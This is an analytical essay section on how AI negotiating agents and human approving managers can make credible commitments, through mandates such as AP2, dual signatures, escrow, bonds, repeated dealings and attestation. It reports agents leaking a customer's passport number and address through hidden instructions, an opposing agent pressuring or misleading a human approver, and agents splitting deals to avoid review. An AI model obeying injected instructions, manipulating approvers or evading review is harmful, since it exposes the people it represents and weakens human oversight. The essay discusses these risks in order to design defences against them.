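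### The approver as a target

B can tell the manager that an offer expires in an hour, leave out an unfavourable term, or send so many requests that the manager stops reading them. Unlike a program, the manager can also get tired. In the earlier study of coding agents, people approved most dangerous commands and refused even fewer of them late in a session.

AI systems could make this kind of pressure easier to apply and more effective. Experiments have shown that conversations with language models can change people's opinions, and a model can tailor its arguments to one person and keep arguing for as long as it takes. These results may not carry over to getting a manager to sign a bad contract, but a firm that relies on its manager's judgement should still assume that the other side's agent will try to influence it.

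People can also trust their own side's machine too much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how, during the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system wrongly classified a British plane as a threat. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system, and it shot the plane down, killing both people on board.

The harm a misled manager can do depends on what the manager controls. If the manager can only veto deals, and B talks the manager into signing a bad one, A is no worse off than it would be without a manager, as long as A's agent would have recommended the same deal anyway. B could also talk the manager into blocking a good deal, but would rarely want to. The danger is greater if A has made its agent less careful because someone will check its recommendations.

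B has much more to gain from persuading a manager who can raise A's limit. In the machine sale, suppose B can persuade the manager to lift the cap of 0.1 with probability *s*, after which the manager's own limit applies. Asking for 0.5 then earns B 0.25*s* on average, while asking for 0.1 earns 0.09. If B has to choose one price, it should try persuasion whenever *s* is above 36 per cent. If it can fall back on 0.1 after failing, it should always try, as long as the attempt itself doesn't reduce its payoff.

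Liu's agents had this kind of approver, a simulated person who could authorise deals that the agents could not accept by themselves. But this person followed fixed rules, so the test measured pressure on the agents and not on the people they represent.

The agents were vulnerable to instructions hidden in the other side's messages, which raised the rate at which they breached a duty by 16 percentage points. One model gave away a customer's passport number and home address because a message described them as part of an automated compliance check. Sales tactics such as false deadlines and invented rules about what the other side could offer hardly changed the rate.

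A person might well have become suspicious of that request, but might also have fallen for the false deadline. Requiring the consent of both an agent and a manager can therefore protect A better than relying on either alone, because B has to get past two different kinds of judgement. This protection requires that whatever fools the agent does not also fool the manager, whether or not the manager is unreadable. If the manager sees only the agent's summary of the deal, both will often be fooled.

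### Hiding the limit without hiding the promise

A can hide how poor a deal its manager would accept without hiding whether the manager will keep to a deal, because the two kinds of refusal happen at different times. In the machine sale, the manager refuses before either side has given anything up, so B loses only a possible sale. In the original pallet swap, the manager refuses after B's pallet has left. B can tolerate knowing nothing about the first kind of refusal as long as it can rule out the second.

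However, evidence that A keeps its deals can also reveal A's limit. If A shows B the contracts from 50 past deals, B learns the prices too. A's manager was willing to accept the highest price A paid for a similar machine, so B has little reason to ask for less. A reference that confirms only that A honoured all 50 deals would reassure B without revealing the prices.

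## Ways to keep human approval and a credible commitment

References about past deals don't help a firm that has just entered the market, and they help little when a firm is about to make its largest deal yet. Such a firm needs another way to convince B that its manager will not wait for B's pallet to leave and then refuse to sign. It could have the manager approve deals in advance, hold both pallets until both firms have signed, penalize refusals, put future business at stake, or prove selected facts about its side.

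### Approving a mandate in advance

The manager can sign a mandate instead of approving A's whole program in advance. A mandate is a statement of what an AI agent may agree to without asking again. It might let A's agent swap up to ten pallets this week with three named firms. B's agent can check the signature and the limits, and it doesn't have to predict the manager's decision because the manager has already made it.

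*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed credentials of this kind for AI agents in general. A third party could use them to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. A user can also write limits into an agent's instructions, but then the other side never learns of them.

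However, a mandate showing that A's agent is allowed to release a pallet still leaves A free to keep it. The mandate works as a commitment only if A's warehouse acts on the agent's decision alone and A cannot later require another signature.

### A purchase under a payment mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates to let AI agents pay for things on a person's behalf. Google has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, as Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes as follows:

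1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One covers what it may buy and from whom, and the other covers payment, including the budget.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that runs on ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the mandates to the user, who signs them. They include an expiry time and a key that identifies the agent.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $95. The merchant signs the finished order, including the price.
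4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this one purchase. They contain a hash of the merchant's order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
5. The merchant checks the order against the user's limits on what to buy, and the provider of the payment credential checks the limits on payment. If both checks succeed, the payment goes ahead, and the merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

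The hash ties the user's consent to a single transaction, so a thief cannot attach the mandate to a different order and the merchant cannot raise the price afterwards. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates themselves after seeing the final price. This approval comes late, but it does the merchant little harm because the merchant still has the shoes.

If the mandate contains a limit that the merchant's system doesn't recognise, the check must fail, and the merchant can then ask the user to approve the order directly.

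The drawback is that the user no longer reviews each purchase. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits cap what a hijacked agent can spend, but it can still buy the wrong shoes for $99. Similarly, A's manager might have noticed that B's parts were an outdated model, but a mandate that lists only part numbers would allow the swap.

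The budget stays fairly private because it is in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see, and because the merchant signs the price before the agent presents any mandate. But a merchant that processes its own payments could learn the budget and remember it for the next sale.

A limit on the total also helps against agents that avoid review by splitting a large swap into many small ones, provided somebody keeps a running total. Suppose A's limit is ten pallets a week and it has already used nine. If B and another firm check the mandate at the same moment, both could find room for one more. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate without a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, and lets payment companies reject duplicates. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a stricter system from their own company, ChainIT. The system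 reserves part of the limit before authorising a deal, so two deals cannot use the same allowance. The agent acts alone within its limits, and a person must approve anything beyond them, such as a payment to someone new.

### When the manager changes their mind

A mandate is no better than a one-sided veto if the manager can withdraw it at any time, because the manager could do so as soon as B's pallet has left. But a mandate the manager can never withdraw offers no protection if circumstances change.

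A compromise is to let the manager withdraw the mandate until the other side relies on it. Under contract law, a seller can often take back an offer until the buyer accepts it. Just before releasing its pallet, B's agent would check whether the mandate was still in force. If it was, A's system would lock the deal, and a later withdrawal would affect only future swaps. Without the lock, the manager could withdraw the mandate in the few minutes between B's check and the departure of B's truck.

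Blackburn and colleagues likewise have the other side check A's authority at the time of the deal rather than when A issued the mandate. A recent copy of the mandate's status is enough for low-risk deals, but riskier ones need a live check.

The checks that AP2's *Agent Authorization* lists for a mandate do not include whether the user has withdrawn it, although the first check refers to a separate draft standard. AP2 relies more on short mandates, and the samples in its documentation last one hour. It also recommends that agents notify users of purchases and give them a way to manage active mandates. A user who changes their mind 20 minutes into a one-hour mandate can tell the agent to stop, but if the agent ignores this, a merchant that makes only the listed checks could accept the mandate for another 40 minutes.

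Once the purchase has gone through, the user can only return the shoes or dispute the charge. The signed mandates and receipts then show what the user approved and what the agent bought. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that people may now give consent well before an agent acts, but banks and regulators still need to know whether the purchase stayed within the limits of that consent.

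The harder a deal is to undo, the more the manager loses by approving it early. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that irreversible tasks need tighter limits on an agent's authority. They also want agents to ask for human verification when a request is technically permissible but doubtful in context. Such a check would undermine A's commitment if A's agent could ask for it after B's pallet had left. If the agent has to ask beforehand, B loses only some time.

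### Making both signatures part of the input

A's manager can keep a late check on the terms if both firms' approvals become inputs that the programs read. Each manager signs the exact deal electronically, and both programs follow the same rule:

*If both managers have signed this deal, release the pallet. Otherwise, keep it.*

B's agent no longer has to predict what A's manager will do, because A's code and the two signatures determine what A does. Either manager can still refuse, but only by cancelling the whole deal.

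This also helps programs that rely on proofs, since B's program can prove that A will release its pallet if both signatures are present.

Simulation also works better, because a signature already in the input is the same at every level of simulation, so refusals no longer accumulate. If each manager independently refuses 3 per cent of deals, both sign 94 per cent of the time and each firm gets 1.88 on average, compared with 76 per cent and 1.53 for the grounded programs with *e* = 0.1.

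Databases solve a similar problem when one transaction changes records on several machines. A bank transfer, for example, must not take money from one account without adding it to the other. The standard method, two-phase commit, relies on a coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks each machine whether it can do its part. A machine that answers yes sets aside what it needs and can no longer back out.
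2. If every machine has answered yes, the coordinator tells them all to go ahead. If any has refused or failed to answer in time, it tells them all to cancel.

In the pallet example, the managers would decide in the first phase. A firm that has said yes must then wait for the coordinator, so its pallet may sit locked in the warehouse if the coordinator's system fails. More seriously, two-phase commit protects against crashes but doesn't stop a firm from cheating. Firm A could say yes in the first phase and keep its pallet in the second.

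### Who goes first

Even an honest exchange of signatures favours whoever signs last. Suppose A signs first and B has a day to decide, and A's pallet has a 50% chance of falling in value to B from 3 to 0.5 by tomorrow. If B signed now, it would gain 2 or lose 0.5, for an average of 0.75. If B waits and signs only if the pallet keeps its value, it gets 1 on average. A's average payoff falls from 2 to 1, because half the time there is no swap.

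A short deadline on A's signature reduces this advantage. In online shopping, the merchant takes the risk of signing first. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires the business to include its signature in the checkout it sends back, before the buyer has committed. This risk matters little to a shop with hundreds of pairs of shoes, but more to a firm with one spare pallet.

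The signatures record what the firms agreed to do, but the firms still have to do it. In a fair exchange, either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that no procedure can guarantee this in general without a trusted third party.

Suppose the firms swap electronic documents one message at a time. Neither can obtain the other's document at the start, and both can at the end, so some message must be the first to give one firm everything it needs. The sender learns nothing by sending it, so it still cannot obtain the document it wants. The receiver can stop there and keep both documents.

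The usual solution is escrow, in which both firms send their pallets to a warehouse that neither controls. The warehouse swaps the pallets if both managers have signed and otherwise returns them. The managers can inspect the goods before signing, so escrow preserves most of the late check. If one manager refuses, the other firm loses only time and the money spent on transport. Some electronic versions involve the third party only if one side stops halfway, which makes the service cheaper.

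Both firms now have to trust the escrow agent. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how such intermediaries can exploit their position. On blockchains, which are shared ledgers that can also run programs, whoever decides the order of transactions can see what traders are about to do and insert their own trades just before or after. Similarly, an escrow warehouse that learned which parts the two firms were short of could buy up the remaining supply.

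Sun and colleagues describe two ways to keep an intermediary honest: require cryptographic proof that it followed the rules, or monitor it and penalise violations. In 2023, producing such proof could make even a small language model such as GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Penalties require less computation, but they fail when the gain from a single violation far exceeds the penalty. One incident of this kind caused a loss of $20 million. A blockchain also cannot verify that a pallet has arrived, so the firms would still have to trust whoever reported it.

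### Putting a price on refusal

Penalties can also apply to A itself. Suppose B releases its pallet first, as in the original example, but A has deposited a sum of money *F* as a bond, which goes to B if A's manager then refuses to sign. Signing gives A 2 and refusing gives A 3 − *F*, so signing is better for A when *F* is greater than 1.

The manager can still block a harmful release. If the manager discovers that releasing the pallet would cost A an extra *H*, perhaps because a production line would have to stop, signing gives A only 2 − *H*. The manager then refuses if

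*H* > *F* − 1.

With a bond of 1.5, the manager refuses whenever the harm exceeds 0.5. The table shows how the size of the bond affects both firms.

| Bond | Harm above which A's manager refuses | B's payoff after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Refuses even without harm | -1 |
| **1.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **3** | 2 | 2 |
| **10** | 9 | 9 |

A bond of 3 leads to the best decisions for the two firms together. Releasing the pallet costs A 1 + *H* and is worth 3 to B, so the release is worthwhile unless *H* is more than 2, which is exactly when the manager refuses. B gets 2 whether or not the manager refuses. Courts often set damages for breach of contract on the same principle. A smaller bond would lead the manager to block some worthwhile releases, and a larger one would lead the manager to approve some that do more harm than good.

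A bond above 3 also gives B a reason to want a refusal. With a bond of 10, B gets 9 if A's manager refuses and only 2 from the swap, so B might send the manager a false warning about the deal. The firms could have the bond paid to a charity instead, but then a refusal would leave B with -1 again.

This calculation includes harm only if A's manager cares about it. If the release would endanger the public, a manager who thinks only of A's payoff may approve it to avoid losing the bond. The firms could waive the bond when a release would be illegal or dangerous, but someone would have to judge whether the excuse was genuine.

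Each firm can post a bond that it loses if it keeps its pallet after the other has released its own. If both bonds are above 1, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium even without readable code. B then doesn't need to know anything about A's manager, because even a hidden veto is no longer profitable. But B must check that the money exists and that A cannot secretly recover it. The bond may also have little effect if A's manager doesn't mind losing A's money.

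Susanne Lohmann studied a similar penalty for overruling in a 1992 model of central banks. A government can keep people's expectations of inflation low by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But such a banker may respond too little to a severe economic shock, so the government keeps the power to overrule the banker and accepts a penalty for using it. In Lohmann's model, the best penalty is above zero but not so large that the government would never overrule the banker. The government never has to, because in a crisis the banker gives it just enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled.

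A's agent could take the banker's role. If it can tell when the harm is large enough for the manager to refuse, it can cancel the swap before B's pallet leaves and avoid losing the bond. B would then see very few vetoes, but the manager's power to refuse would still affect which deals went ahead.

### Future business as a bond

If the firms expect to trade again, the threat of losing future business can replace A's deposit. If B can see every veto and permanently stops dealing with A after the first one, honouring deals is in A's interest as long as the discount factor, δ, is at least 1/3. The discount factor is the value of a payoff in the next swap relative to the same payoff now, allowing for the chance that there will be no next swap.

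This assumes that a good manager never refuses. Suppose instead that the manager has an honest reason to refuse 3 per cent of the time, and that B cannot tell honest refusals from selfish ones. If every refusal gives A 3 and B -1, the threshold for δ is still 1/3. But permanent punishment now ends the relationship after about 33 swaps on average, even if nobody cheats.

B could instead skip only the next swap after each refusal. A then gains 1 now from a selfish refusal but loses a swap worth about 2 next time. The table shows B's total payoff when δ is 0.99 and A's manager refuses only for honest reasons.

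| B's response to a refusal | Lowest δ at which A honours deals | B's total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Never deals with A again** | 1/3 | 48 |
| **Skips one swap** | 1/2 | 185 |
| **Does nothing** | None | 191 |

If B punishes a refusal permanently, it loses three quarters of what it could have had, compared with about 3 per cent if it skips only one swap. The milder punishment works only if A is more patient, because A has less future business to lose. B cannot ignore refusals, because the manager would then refuse every time.

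B also cannot excuse refusals for good reasons unless it can check those reasons. If the manager could refuse without penalty by reporting a safety problem, a selfish manager would report one every time. An independent inspector's report could solve this, but B would have to trust the inspector.

The value of future business also limits how large a deal the relationship can protect. If punishment is permanent, there are no honest refusals and δ is 0.9, A's future swaps are worth 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + … = 18 today. A gains *s* by refusing a swap *s* times the usual size, so B should not rely on the relationship for a swap more than 18 times the usual size.

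Other firms could help to punish A if they learned of its vetoes. The signed receipts in AP2 may not show these vetoes, because each receipt refers to a mandate that an agent has presented. If a person declines to sign, there may be no mandate and therefore no receipt. To learn of vetoes, other firms would need a separate record of each request for approval.

### Revealing facts on conditions

A may be willing to reveal private information only to a firm that has promised not to misuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lets players make this a condition. Each player submits a device, a binding rule that determines what the player will do and who will receive its private information. If everyone submits the agreed devices, the devices disclose everything to each other and carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits something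 else, the others tell that player nothing and punish it.

This solves the problem in their example of the country with a strong army and a hidden weak point. The country can admit inspectors on condition that its rival has already committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a fair division of the territory.

Both sides of the machine sale can gain if A can prove its limit, perhaps with a contract showing what it will earn from the machine. B's program commits to charging 60 per cent of whatever limit A proves, and A's device reveals the limit only to a program with this commitment. Every sale then goes through. On average, A gains 0.2 and B gains 0.3, compared with 0.125 and 0.25 when the limit was hidden.

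DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others kept their secrets from it and punished it. They also show how to build the devices as programs. Like Oesterheld's grounded program, each one simulates the others but sometimes discloses and cooperates without checking, which stops the chain of simulations. Skipping the check makes the program slightly exploitable. If it does so 1 per cent of the time and the highest possible payoff is 3, a player can gain at most about 0.06 by submitting a different program.

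A player who reads another's source code may find private information in it. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from that information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the decisions. If a copy tried to send out a secret that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

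All this assumes that a player can withhold information but cannot disclose false information. That is reasonable for the strength of an army or the terms of a contract, but B cannot inspect a manager's intention to sign. Even if the promise is put in a conditional device, a manager who plans to refuse can make the same promise as one who plans to sign, and a sincere manager may change their mind after B's pallet has left.

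The manager can disclose evidence of their intention, such as their employment contract, bonus terms or past decisions. This may be enough, since B only needs to judge the intention correctly about two thirds of the time. Signing a binding mandate is stronger, because B then doesn't need to know what the manager intends.

### Proving which program runs

A published program reassures B only if A actually runs it, and DiGiovanni and Clifton name this requirement as an obstacle to using their devices. Hardware attestation addresses it by having a chip in A's server compute a hash of the program as it loads and sign the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. B can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the code that A published.

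Attestation can show that A's program contains an approval step and whose signature that step requires, but not how that person will decide. In the system that Blackburn and colleagues describe, the agent uses keys protected by secure hardware, while a person who approves an exceptional payment must pass a biometric check. The check proves who approved which payment, but only after they approve it.

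B still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that the attested program controls the warehouse door. If A's staff can stop a truck by hand, the attested program's output is only a recommendation.

But attestation can also show what the manager cannot do. A's program might accept a refusal only until B's pallet leaves, or pay out the bond automatically if the manager refuses later. These rules are ordinary code, so B can read them and verify that they are in force.

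| Design | Credibility gained | Secrecy kept | Late human check kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate in advance** | High within the limits, if the mandate binds A | Limits that don't concern the deal | Only until B relies on the mandate |
| **Both signatures, with escrow** | High, if the escrow agent is honest | The manager's limit and reasons | Yes, until the swap |
| **Bond of 1.5** | Refusing for a gain of 1 no longer pays | The manager's limit and reasons | Yes, for harm above 0.5 |
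| **Repeated dealings** | Enough for deals of ordinary size | Reasons, but not past vetoes | Yes, at the cost of future business |
| **Conditional disclosure** | Only for facts that A can prove | Everything, until B commits | Yes |
| **Attestation** | Shows the program and its approval step | The manager's limit and reasons | Yes |

A could use several of these designs, depending on the size of the swap. A mandate could cover single-pallet swaps, the prospect of future business could protect somewhat larger ones, and the largest could go through escrow with both managers' signatures. Attestation would let B confirm that A's program applied the right rule to each swap.

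A's manager would then have far fewer requests to review and might review them better. But the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so for the largest deals A would need to do more to help its manager than send fewer requests.
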